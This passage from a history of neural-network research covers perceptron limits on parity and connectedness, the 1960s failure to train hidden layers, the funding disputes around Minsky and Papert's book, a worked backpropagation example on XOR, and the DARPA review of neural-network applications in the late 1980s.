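s ≤ θ, s + a > θ, s + b > θ, and s + a + b ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives 2s + a + b > 2θ, and adding the outer two gives 2s + a + b ≤ 2θ. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends of a figure in place of the two inputs.

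An ordinary computer program can easily solve both problems by working through the picture step by step. For parity, it only has to store whether the count so far is odd. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert gave a program that scans the picture, traces each new edge it finds, and stores at most two positions at a time.

### What the theorems cover

The order and patch results apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed detectors, each connected to only part of the picture. They do not establish what a network could do if its hidden units were connected to the whole picture.

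Minsky and Papert themselves gave an example of how much this matters. The physicist Augusto Gamba had built machines in which every hidden unit was a threshold unit that could receive signals from all the points. To compute parity, the hidden units can be given thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each fires when the number of black points exceeds its threshold. If n points are black, n hidden units fire. If their weights into the output unit alternate between +1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 when n is odd and 0 when n is even. About 400 hidden units would be enough to compute parity for the Mark I's whole grid.

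Minsky and Papert were "quite certain" that connectedness would stay out of reach of such machines, but they had no proof. They conjectured that the number of hidden units would have to approach the number of closed curves that fit in the grid, and admitted that their method of averaging over shuffles did not extend to two layers. Their 1969 book contains many theorems about one layer of weights, but for several layers it still offers only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

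### No slope to follow

People who already knew the answer chose the weights in the parity machine and the XOR network. A learning machine has to find its weights from examples, and the hard threshold caused a problem for learning that more hidden units could not solve.

If the hidden unit's two incoming weights in the XOR network start at 0.6 instead of 1, its sum for the input (1,1) is 1.2. That is below its threshold of 1.5, so it stays off, and the output unit receives 2 and wrongly gives 1. Raising one of the weights to 0.7 and then to 0.8 increases the hidden unit's sum to 1.3 and then to 1.4, but the unit stays off and the error doesn't change. Once that weight passes 0.9, the hidden unit switches on and the error disappears all at once.

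Trying small changes to the weights therefore doesn't show which ones are helpful and which are useless or harmful, and this was the form the credit assignment problem took in the 1960s. Mathematically, the slope of the error with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weight is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule avoids the difficulty at an output unit, because it compares the sum before the threshold with a known target. A hidden unit has no known target. Taking away its threshold does not help either. If hidden unit j has incoming weights aᵢⱼ and an outgoing weight bⱼ, and simply passes on its sum, the output unit receives

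Σⱼ bⱼ (Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ) = Σᵢ (Σⱼ bⱼaᵢⱼ) xᵢ,

which a single layer with weights Σⱼ bⱼaᵢⱼ could produce just as well. Minsky and Papert noted this collapse in their discussion of Gamba's machines. So hidden units are useless without something like a threshold, and a hard threshold hides the effect of their weights. A smooth curve in place of the sudden step gets round both problems, but none of the three groups built its training on one.

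### The builders leave

In 1962 Widrow, at Stanford, described a way to train a network in which both layers of weights could change. When the output was wrong, the trainer first looked for the smallest set of first-layer Adalines whose adjustment would correct it, and adjusted the second layer only if no combination worked. Widrow hoped that a first layer trained this way would produce signals that hardly changed when a picture moved, turned or grew. He reported good results with three Adalines in the first layer and one in the second. But the number of possible combinations rises from seven with three first-layer units to more than a billion with 30, and the method was not guaranteed to find weights that worked.

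Widrow's group could train the first layer of a Madaline as long as the second layer was fixed, because they knew what the second layer would do with each signal. They had no general rule for training a network when both layers could change, and their attempts did not work on a larger scale. "We tried, and tried, and tried," Widrow roughly told Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. He said this lack of success was the main reason, if there was one, why he stopped working on neural networks.

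Widrow had a more promising use for the LMS rule in adaptive filters. The rule worked very well on a single unit with no threshold, and he could prove that it would succeed there. His group used it in antennas that learned to ignore a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky's team used adaptive filters to correct distortion on telephone lines, which let a modem send about four times as much data with no loss of reliability. Widrow liked to describe such a filter as a neural network with one neuron.

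He dated the change to 1965 or 1966, when he recalled Hoff leaving for the chip-maker Intel. Intel was not founded until 1968, so he must have misremembered something. But the group published its work on antennas in 1967, so the change still dates to the mid-1960s.

At SRI, Minos's builders wanted to make its second layer trainable too. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, wrote in his 1965 book *Learning Machines* that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of a layered machine. Charles Rosen said everybody knew about the problem and that it was the most critical one. Money was also running out, and each small improvement took more work than the last.

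The SRI group had also been impressed by a program that Larry Roberts had written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched the lines with stored knowledge of the blocks' geometry. This was symbolic AI, but it dealt with vision, which was what the group cared about. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them Lisp, and proposed to build a mobile robot. Rosen took one and a half to two years to win ARPA's support for the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's history. The robot, Shakey, made SRI a leading centre of symbolic AI. Peter Hart, who joined in 1966, found that work on perceptrons and Adalines was largely over by the late 1960s.

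### Which came first

Neural-network research was already in decline when *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for killing the field, appeared in 1969. Progress had slowed in the early 1960s, and the Stanford and SRI researchers had left around 1965–66. Widrow, who was no longer in the field when he read the book, thought that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it useless, and that their results were irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied. But his group had never managed to train those networks, which weakens his reply.

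Minsky's arguments had reached the field long before the book, however. In a 1961 survey he wrote that networks with simple random connections could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts", which is the connectedness problem. He and Rosenblatt, who had attended the same New York high school, argued about perceptrons publicly at conferences. Minsky also visited SRI as a consultant a couple of times, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The book appeared too late to have caused these departures, but Minsky and Papert could still have contributed to them.

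Widrow's case is the best evidence for a technical dead end. He did not move to symbolic AI or seek its funding, and he kept using his own learning rule. His explanation might partly reflect hindsight, because Olazaran interviewed him after backpropagation had made hidden layers famous. But Hawkins in 1961, Rosenblatt in 1962 and Nilsson in 1965 all named the same obstacle in print, without that hindsight.

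Rosenblatt's big promises probably made him enemies, and a backlash against his publicity is another common explanation for the stall. An unnamed scientist quoted by the historian Pamela McCorduck called him "a press agent's dream". But symbolic AI kept its support despite publicity at least as wild, so big promises don't explain why Rosenblatt's programme lost its own. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the SRI researchers criticised the article heavily, but Rosen thought the attention had done the group some good.

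### Navy money and ARPA money

Rosenblatt's main, and possibly only, backer was the Office of Naval Research (ONR). Marvin Denicoff, who worked on ONR's AI funding, remembered typical sums of $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, on a project. Rosenblatt wanted to build large machines that needed money on ARPA's scale, but he never got it. According to Denicoff, neither ARPA nor the National Science Foundation provided it, and Rosenblatt's difficulty was that he promised scientific results rather than large practical benefits.

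ARPA's money went to symbolic AI, and some of it paid for research into what perceptrons could not do. Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper acknowledges support from Project MAC, an ARPA-sponsored programme at MIT, under contracts from the Office of Naval Research (ONR). So the Navy office that had launched the perceptron also administered some of its critics' funding.

Changes in American research funding also worked against Rosenblatt. Spending on science had grown very fast after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but the growth slowed from about 1965, and officials asked more often what the research was for. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required the research it funded to have a direct military use. Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell, called Rosenblatt a victim of this amendment and said that his funding, once hundreds of thousands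 of dollars a year, had "melted like summer snow".

O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's, unless O'Brien was adding up all of Rosenblatt's projects or ONR was unusually generous to Rosenblatt. The amendment came too late to explain the whole decline. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the 1969 book, and the book came out before the 1970 budget could have had much effect.

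Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, doubted that more money would have saved the perceptron and thought a large machine would have been pointless. Denicoff believed that any research programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years. Both men had reason to defend their office's decisions, but the mathematics supports their doubts, because more association units of the same kind would not have let a perceptron compute parity or connectedness on a large grid. Minsky and Papert also reported that existing machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse on harder ones, and that making them larger or running them for longer seldom helped much. Paying people to keep working on hidden layers might have achieved more than building a bigger Mark I, which would have achieved very little. But nobody seems to have offered to fund that work, and it is unclear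 whether the computers of the time could have run the resulting networks.

### A book with a purpose

Minsky and Papert were not neutral about neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" in the energy behind their research. He wrote that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort go into misleading attempts to apply neural networks to practical problems. Minsky gave Olazaran a similar account. He said that by 1965 neural-network researchers were asking for money to build bigger machines although they didn't seem to be making progress, and that he and Papert then tried to work out what such machines could do.

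Papert retold the affair as a fairy tale. Cybernetics has two daughters, one who builds models of the mind from artificial neurons and one who builds them from computer programs. When the rich Lord DARPA arrives, the second daughter grows jealous and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her sister. Like the huntsman in Snow White, they bring back a pig's heart instead. Papert meant that readers took his and Minsky's book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown much less. He conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer perceptrons were central to the subject. But he mostly blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of judging each kind of machine as good or bad for everything, and said that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do.

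Minsky wrote this in the middle of the second boom, when it was no longer an advantage to be known as the man who had killed neural networks. His tone was different in 1981, before the boom, when he told the New Yorker that thousands of papers on perceptrons had come out before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He even regretted that the book was so thorough that it left no easy problems for students.

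*Perceptrons* (1969) fits parts of both accounts. Minsky and Papert called most of the writing on perceptrons "without scientific value" and described their motive as a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a romantic belief in knowledge spread throughout a network. But they also said they had nothing against learning machines. They held that a machine learns quickly only if its designers build in some structure that suits the task. They also thought the early enthusiasts had been less wrong than the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims.

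Some later researchers have seen the book as more than an attack. In *Foreword*, his introduction to a reissue, the machine-learning researcher Bottou (2017) argued that Minsky and Papert understood something missing from neural-network research in the 1960s and 1980s, and probably from recent deep learning too.

### How the argument closed

Olazaran distinguishes what Minsky and Papert proved from what people thought they had proved. He argues that researchers could reasonably have read the results in more than one way, and that the hostile reading won because symbolic AI had the institutions, the money and the computers. On his account, the verdict that neural networks were not worth pursuing resulted from symbolic AI's victory and so could not have caused it.

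David Block, a mathematician and colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell, reviewed Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* in 1970. He accepted the theorems but pointed out that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's own cover showed two spiral-like patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Rosenblatt wanted a model of human perception, so a machine that failed where people fail did not count against his work. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for "the final structure". He wrote that enthusiasts cared about perceptrons with several layers and with feedback, and that most of what those could do was still unexplored.

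The reply about human vision is a good one only if the aim is to model the brain. An engineer who wants a machine to inspect photographs needs it to tell one object from two. Rosenblatt had listed separating a figure from its background among his most baffling problems, so he clearly didn't regard this area as a success. Block's reply about multilayer networks is stronger because Minsky and Papert had only a hunch about them, though Block had no more than hope to support his own view.

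Olazaran goes too far when he finds nothing intrinsically compelling in the critique. The parity theorem was true regardless of who had money or allies, and Rosenblatt's side never tried to refute it. But its meaning for the future of the field was a matter of judgement, and Olazaran is right that money and standing counted for a great deal in that judgement. Symbolic AI had serious unsolved problems of its own, but ARPA gave its researchers years to work on them. They also had privileged access to the digital computers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and those computers got better every year. The machines of Rosenblatt, Widrow and SRI stored their weights in analogue hardware while analogue computers were losing their market.

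By 1976 the field had settled on the symbolic approach, and Newell and Simon cited the lack of any specific competing hypothesis about how intelligence might work as evidence for that approach. Few people by then had the money or encouragement to develop one. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later recalled that Minsky and Papert had met his results with indifference and political hostility.

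The technical and social explanations account for different parts of the stall. The failure to train hidden layers better explains why capable people who had spent years on neural networks left in the mid-1960s. It doesn't explain well why so few newcomers replaced them, since a famous unsolved problem can attract students as easily as deter them. The lack of money, the success of symbolic AI and the reputation of Minsky and Papert's book explain that more convincingly.

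### Rosenblatt's last years

Rosenblatt kept building perceptrons at Cornell, where his equipment filled a large room. His last big project, Tobermory, was named after a talking cat in a Saki story and was meant to see, hear and speak. As O'Brien remembered it, the goal was for the machine to notice a mouse running across the room and say what it was. Rosenblatt divided his time between perceptrons, experiments on whether memories could pass from one rat to another, and work on a way to detect planets around other stars.

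Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on Chesapeake Bay in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. His death did not cause the stall, since the other two groups had been gone for about five years and most of his own funding had disappeared. But it removed the one well-known scientist still committed to reviving the perceptron, less than two years after the book that attacked it. He had published no full reply to the book, and Block's review remained the closest thing to an official one. The researchers who continued with neural networks in the 1970s, including Grossberg, worked mostly as scattered individuals.

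## How backpropagation trained hidden layers

The groups that left the field around 1965 could train an output unit but not the hidden units feeding it, because with a hard threshold, a small change in a weight usually leaves a unit's output unchanged. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so a small change in any weight has a measurable effect on the error. It then calculates all these effects in one pass from the output back to the input. Five people or groups found this method between 1970 and 1985, but it didn't catch on until 1986.

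### A curve in place of the step

The usual replacement for the threshold is the logistic function,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where s is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, which is the old threshold with its sign reversed. The function gives 0.02 when s is −4, 0.5 when s is 0 and 0.98 when s is 4, so a unit with a strong input still behaves much like a switch. In between, the output rises gradually. The slope at any point is σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), which is 0.25 in the middle and close to 0 at both ends.

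In the earlier XOR network, the hidden unit's incoming weights started at 0.6 instead of 1, and raising one of them to 0.7 changed nothing. With the curve, the same change raises the hidden unit's signal for the input (1,1) from 0.426 to 0.450. The network's output, which should be 0, falls from 0.657 to 0.646, a small improvement that shows which way to move the weight.

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) required each hidden unit to use a function that has a slope everywhere but is not a straight line, because a network whose hidden units only pass on their sums can compute nothing that a single layer can't.

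### The chain rule, layer by layer

Take a network with inputs xᵢ, one hidden layer and one output unit. Hidden unit j receives the inputs through weights aᵢⱼ and sends its signal hⱼ to the output unit through a weight bⱼ. The forward pass calculates

sⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ, hⱼ = σ(sⱼ), s = Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ, y = σ(s).

An extra input and an extra hidden signal, both fixed at 1, supply the biases. If the correct output is t, the error is E = ½(t − y)².

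Learning by gradient descent means finding the slope of E with respect to each weight and moving the weight a little in the downhill direction. The chain rule of calculus says that when one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the slopes of the steps multiply. An outgoing weight bⱼ affects s, which affects y, which affects E:

∂E/∂bⱼ = −(t − y) × y(1 − y) × hⱼ.

Write δ for (t − y)y(1 − y), the error signal of the output unit. A downhill step of size η is then

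bⱼ ← bⱼ + ηδhⱼ.

This is close to Widrow and Hoff's LMS rule, but it uses y instead of the raw sum and multiplies by the slope of the curve, y(1 − y).

An incoming weight aᵢⱼ has a longer path to the error, through the hidden unit's sum and signal:

∂E/∂aᵢⱼ = −(t − y)y(1 − y) × bⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × xᵢ.

The part before bⱼ is −δ, which the previous step has already produced. The hidden unit therefore gets an error signal of its own, and its incoming weights follow the same kind of rule as before:

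δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)bⱼδ, aᵢⱼ ← aᵢⱼ + ηδⱼxᵢ.

This solves the credit assignment problem that Widrow and the SRI group had been unable to solve. Nobody has to specify a correct output for the hidden unit. Its error signal is the output unit's error signal multiplied by the weight between the two units and by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. If the hidden unit feeds several output units, these products are added together: δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ)(bⱼ₁δ₁ + bⱼ₂δ₂ + …). With more hidden layers, the same formula gives each layer's error signals from those of the layer above, though repeated multiplication by small slopes can make the signals fade.

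Backpropagation finds the slopes with far less computation than nudging each weight in turn and running the network again. In a network with a million weights, nudging would take a million extra runs for every example. A backward pass finds all million slopes with about as much computation as one forward pass.

### One pass on exclusive-or

This example reuses the XOR network with its faulty starting weights of 0.6. Both inputs go to the hidden unit and directly to the output unit. The input is (1,1), the correct output is 0, and η is 1.

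The forward pass gives:

- hidden sum: 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the hidden signal is 0.4256
- output sum: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4256 − 0.5 = 0.649, so the output is 0.657
- error: ½ × 0.657² = 0.216

The backward pass gives:

- output unit's error signal: (0 − 0.657) × 0.657 × 0.343 = −0.148
- hidden unit's error signal: 0.4256 × 0.5744 × (−2) × (−0.148) = 0.072

The output unit's error signal is negative because its output is too high. The hidden unit's error signal is positive because that unit suppresses the output unit through the weight of −2 and should suppress it more. Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the signal it carries.

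| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to hidden unit | 0.6 | +0.072 | 0.672 |
| Hidden unit's bias | −1.5 | +0.072 | −1.428 |
| Each input to output unit | 1 | −0.148 | 0.852 |
| Hidden unit to output unit | −2 | −0.063 | −2.063 |
| Output unit's bias | −0.5 | −0.148 | −0.648 |

With the new weights, the output for (1,1) drops from 0.657 to 0.517 and the error from 0.216 to 0.134.

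But the other inputs share these weights. The output for (1,0), which should be 1, falls from 0.480 to 0.388, and the total error over all four inputs rises from 0.529 to 0.542. Adding up the changes for all four inputs before applying them instead lowers the total error to 0.526. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used this method, adding up the slopes over all the examples before changing any weight.

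They also started from small random weights, because if all the weights start out equal, the hidden units in a layer receive identical error signals and remain identical. To speed up learning, they used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous weight change, often 0.9, to each new one. At 0.9, the steps on a steady slope grow to ten times their normal size, while the sideways steps in a narrow valley largely cancel out.

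In one run described in the 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output on XOR in 558 sweeps through the four inputs. The hidden unit came on only when both inputs were 0, whereas a human designer would have made it detect (1,1). The direct connections handled (1,1) instead.

### Five inventions

The mathematics of backpropagation came from outside neural-network research. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers used very similar calculations to study how to steer a process towards a desired result. Yann LeCun, who later developed backpropagation independently, wrote in 1988 that one could credit the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, among others, with its discovery. Seppo Linnainmaa described the backward calculation of derivatives in his 1970 master's thesis, which he wrote in Finnish and never published.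 His 1976 paper in English had no influence on neural-network research.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. By his own account, he visited Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and argued that real neurons vary their firing continuously, which makes derivatives possible and gets around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Minsky replied that every modeller knew neurons followed McCulloch and Pitts's on-or-off unit, and that the work was not promising. In 1972 Werbos wrote a simple twenty-page paper on training multilayer perceptrons. A Harvard scientist told him it would work but was not enough for a doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch suggested a political application, so in his 1974 thesis Werbos used the method to predict nationalism and social communication, mentioning neural networks only in passing.

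Minsky remembered it in largely the same way. He recalled that Werbos had thought of the idea. Minsky called it trivial and said he had considered it impractical because it learned slowly and was likely to get stuck.

Werbos tried again in 1981, asking Charles Smith, then at MIT, to support a neural-network project. According to Werbos, Smith said the idea was workable but a civil servant was the wrong person to pursue it. Smith then moved to the System Development Foundation, which helped fund research by Rumelhart's group. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the group by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publishing. The only evidence is the two men's recollections.

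Hinton dates his group's version of backpropagation to 1981. He, Rumelhart and Williams tried it on a problem, found that it did not work very well, and abandoned it. When he returned to it in 1985, he found that it worked rather well. That same year, David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France published similar methods, and neither has disputed the credit with Rumelhart's group.

Hinton, meanwhile, preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random until the network reaches a balance. It could train hidden units, but unlike backpropagation, it had to reach this balance in two separate phases and needed every connection to work equally in both directions. Hinton was so convinced by Boltzmann machines that in 1985 he gave up co-editing the group's book to work on them. He later called this "a big mistake", according to the Golden Goose Award, a prize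 for research funded by the American government.

### What the 1986 paper demonstrated

The four-page paper in *Nature* concentrates on what hidden units learn. One task was to decide whether a row of six 0s and 1s is symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence either way, so a network without hidden units cannot do it. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, a network with two hidden units had learned an elegant solution.

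In each of the two hidden units, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The three pairs had weights of about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, close to a ratio of 1:2:4. Because this ratio matches the place values of binary numbers, two different halves could not cancel. The second unit had the same weights as the first with the signs reversed, so an imbalance in either direction turned on one of the units, which switched the output off.

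The other main task involved two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. It had a separate input unit for each person, so nothing in the input showed that Colin was English or which generation he belonged to. These 24 units fed into six hidden units. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six mainly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also answered correctly on the four facts left out of training.

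The experiment proves little about accuracy, because it had only four test questions and the matching trees made them easier by letting the network apply what it had learned about one family to the other. It is much better evidence that backpropagation can create features. The hidden units had learned to represent generation and nationality, which no designer had put in, whereas Rosenblatt's association units had random, fixed wiring. The symmetry network also created its own features, on a smaller scale. Rumelhart and colleagues considered this ability the main difference from the perceptron. They did not claim that brains learn by backpropagation.

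### The PDP volumes

The same year, the group published a two-volume book, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), which researchers called PDP. One chapter gave a longer account of backpropagation. The section on basic mechanisms also covered Boltzmann machines, a statistical approach called harmony theory, and competitive learning, in which hidden units find patterns without being given correct answers.

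Rumelhart and James McClelland's larger aim was psychological. Since the 1970s they had worked together on why context changes what people see. For example, the same three strokes can look like different letters in different words. Symbolic models couldn't explain this because they identified each letter before considering the word. *Parallel Distributed Processing* offered a general alternative, in which many simple units work at once and the network reconstructs memories from its weights instead of storing them as files. It gave psychologists models to run and test, and has been cited over 30,000 times, according to the Golden Goose Award.

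Many of those models didn't use backpropagation. The modellers chose the internal representation by hand for their chapter on how children learn the past tense of verbs. The programme had momentum before backpropagation, its best learning method, was ready.

The backpropagation chapter has the most direct reply to *Perceptrons*. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with four inputs and four hidden units on parity. The network learned a mirror image of the parity network built by hand from Gamba's units. The number of hidden units that came on equaled the number of 0s in the input. The three researchers concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was "misplaced".

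### Why only in 1986

The demonstrations were too small for a shortage of computing power to explain the delay. The family-tree network had 576 connections apart from biases, and its training consisted of 150,000 presentations. The forward passes required about 86 million multiplications and the backward passes perhaps twice as many, which a large computer of 1970 could have finished within hours. Papert wrote in 1988 that the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

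Papert also told an interviewer that there had been nothing to discover, since everybody in the 1960s knew about hill-climbing, the general method of improving a system by small steps. This is hard to reconcile with the years that Widrow's group and the SRI group spent looking for a way to train two layers. Widrow wrote in 1990 that the idea never occurred to researchers in the 1960s, largely because they worked almost entirely with hard thresholds. Terrence Sejnowski, who co-invented the Boltzmann machine, thought the change from a step to a curve looked tiny but was mathematically "like night to day".

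That explains the 1960s but not the 1970s, when Werbos had both the curve and the algorithm. He had no collaborators in the field and no money for neural networks, and the people whose approval he needed thought the subject was closed. Rumelhart's group had a growing community to publish in, and support from the Office of Naval Research and the foundation that Smith had joined. The Boltzmann machine had also shown in 1985 that hidden units could learn, which led other researchers to look for simpler ways to train them.

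Still, its reception can't fully explain the delay, because Hinton's own group dropped the method for four years with no hostile committee to persuade. The equations didn't make clear what the algorithm could do, and one poor result put off three people who wanted it to work. The symmetry and family-tree networks showed what it could do. LeCun put it well in 1988, writing of the Rumelhart group's work that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm".

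### The objections of 1988

Minsky and Papert answered in a new chapter for a 1988 reissue of *Perceptrons*. They accepted that backpropagation calculates the slope correctly, but called it merely one way to do so. Knowing the slope does not remove the weakness of hill-climbing, which can stop on a small peak far below the summit. A network reducing its error can likewise stop at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse although much better weights exist elsewhere. Because backpropagation lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee of finding a solution if one exists, they wrote that it could, in that narrow sense, be considered the less powerful of the two.

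Minsky and Papert also doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. The four-input parity network needed 2,825 presentations of each of its 16 patterns, or 45,200 in all. They said nobody could tell whether this was a good result without knowing why it took so many. Papert raised the same question about the 2,232 presentations for XOR. He pointed out that the task combines two easier ones, recognizing (1,0) and recognizing (0,1), and that putting both into the same weights makes each harder to learn. *Perceptrons* had proved that for some tasks this added difficulty has no upper limit. Papert thought connectionists were assuming their new networks were free of the problem until someone proved otherwise.

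The reply to the charge that networks would get stuck was experimental evidence, most of it already published. Rumelhart and colleagues had trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and had seen only two get stuck. Both had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. They gave the correct output for two inputs and 0.5 for the other two, and further training made the weights larger without reducing the error. Extra hidden units seemed to help. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. The *Nature* paper suggested that extra connections help because each one adds a dimension in which the weights can move, and so another possible way around a barrier.

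The connectionists could say much less about scale. They had early results on larger tasks, such as NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, but no theory that could predict how networks thousands of times bigger would behave. Their claim that the method found solutions in virtually every case was too strong even for small networks, because researchers later found that success could depend heavily on the random starting weights. Minsky also softened his position, telling an interviewer that "efficient" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s and that a million was not so bad with faster computers. He still doubted that the networks could learn anything difficult.

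### Why large networks rarely get stuck

The suggestion about extra connections has held up well, and for one kind of network a short proof shows why. Suppose that the output unit simply passes on its sum, and that training has stopped because the slopes for all the outgoing weights are 0. Write eₙ for the remaining error t − y on example n, and hⱼₙ for hidden unit j's signal on that example. A slope of 0 for the weight bⱼ means that

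e₁hⱼ₁ + e₂hⱼ₂ + … + e_N hⱼ_N = 0.

Each hidden unit gives one such equation, and the N errors are the unknowns. If at least N hidden units have independent patterns of response to the examples, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the only solution is that every error is 0. A network with at least N hidden units therefore can't settle at a bad set of weights unless fewer than N of those patterns are independent.

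Since about 2018, theorists have shown that in extremely wide networks with random starting weights, the weights need to move so little that this independence still holds, and gradient descent drives the training error close to 0. These proofs usually assume networks far wider than anyone uses. The result also applies only to the training examples, and a network can fit those perfectly while doing badly on new ones. It does not directly cover large language models, which train on more text than they could fit exactly.

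A looser argument applies more widely. A point with zero slope is a trap only if the error rises in every direction from it. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, such a point would be a trap about once in a million times in a network with 20 weights, and practically never in one with millions. It would nearly always be a saddle, where the error falls in at least one direction. The directions are not independent, so this is an intuition, not a proof, but it fits the common experience that training a large network slows down on flat stretches more often than it stops in bad minima. Although hill-climbing has no general guarantee, as Minsky and Papert said, they were wrong to expect the danger of getting trapped to grow with the size of the network.

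### Small problems and large ones

Their choice of parity as a test was fair but unrepresentative. Changing any one input reverses the correct answer, so almost identical examples pull the weights in opposite directions, and parity over many inputs is still very hard to learn by gradient descent. Two nearly identical photographs or recordings of speech usually have the same correct answer, so what a network learns from one helps with the other. A network's performance on parity is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on photographs. This is consistent with Papert's own advice to study tasks rather than machines.

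The other test was connectedness, and Minsky and Papert maintained in 1988 that multilayer networks would be no better at it than perceptrons. In a later online comment, Minsky rightly insisted that backpropagation had refuted none of the theorems in *Perceptrons*. He added that a network without loops would need a number of layers of the order of the number of points in the picture to recognise connectedness, but admitted that he had no decent proof.

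That claim is mistaken, because a network can find long paths by repeatedly doubling the path length it checks. One layer marks every pair of neighbouring black points. Two points are then joined by a path of at most two steps if some point is within one step of both, by a path of at most four steps if some point is within two steps of both, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers of threshold units, one to test every possible midpoint and one to combine the results. On the Mark I's grid of 400 points, nine doublings cover any possible path, so about 20 layers are enough, rather than 400. Each doubling needs 64 million units, but that number grows with the cube of the number of points, not exponentially. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and backpropagation might never find them.

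The general warning about scale looked sound for more than twenty years. It failed in 2012, when Hinton and two students used backpropagation to train AlexNet on a large collection of images. The Golden Goose Award credits the later surge in AI to ever larger networks trained the same way. But the connectionists had not expected such a long wait either. "We thought it would solve everything," Hinton recalled of backpropagation, adding that he and his colleagues were a bit puzzled when it didn't.

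## What the second boom produced

For a few years after 1986, many people shared Hinton's hope that backpropagation would solve everything. Rappa and Debackere, who had traced the field's sixfold growth up to 1988, surveyed 700 researchers from thirty countries in 1990 and found that three-quarters had joined the field since 1984. Most came from other subjects, and the boom was largely made up of engineers, who wanted machines that worked. Electrical engineering supplied 34% of the researchers, the physical sciences 19% and computer science 18%. Only about 5% came from psychology and cognitive science, where the PDP group had its roots.

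Many newcomers knew little about the first boom. When Widrow went to a neural-network meeting at Snowbird, Utah, in 1986, a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself. He remembered the meeting as being like a family reunion with people he had never met. He said some of the talks made sense and some didn't, but no one was very critical.

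Companies entered the field quickly. At the 1987 San Diego conference, which drew 1,500 people by one count and about 2,000 by another, 25 vendors showed products. By February 1989, more than 100 companies were working on neural networks, including IBM, AT&T and Fujitsu, according to an article reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives*. By the end of 1990 there were about 300 vendors worldwide. Many of the early start-ups sold software and circuit boards for experimenting with neural networks, so their sales were a better measure of curiosity about the technology than of its usefulness.

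### What DARPA's panels found

DARPA wanted to know whether the excitement was justified. Its call for position papers brought almost 300 replies, and in October 1987 it started a five-month review with Widrow as director. The reviewers heard some 250 presentations, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). The physicist Richard Feynman gave them three questions to ask: What good are neural networks? How do you know? What other techniques could do the same job, and how well?

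The panels looked at 77 applications, of which only four were in use or being installed:

- An adaptive equaliser, made of a single unit, stabilised voice signals on virtually all long-distance telephone systems.
- A single-layer network monitored a production line for fluorescent lamps and stopped it when something went wrong.
- A word recogniser from Intel had a vocabulary of 100 words.
- A system from the start-up Nestor assessed loan applicants, and was reportedly as good at spotting bad risks as the best human loan officer.

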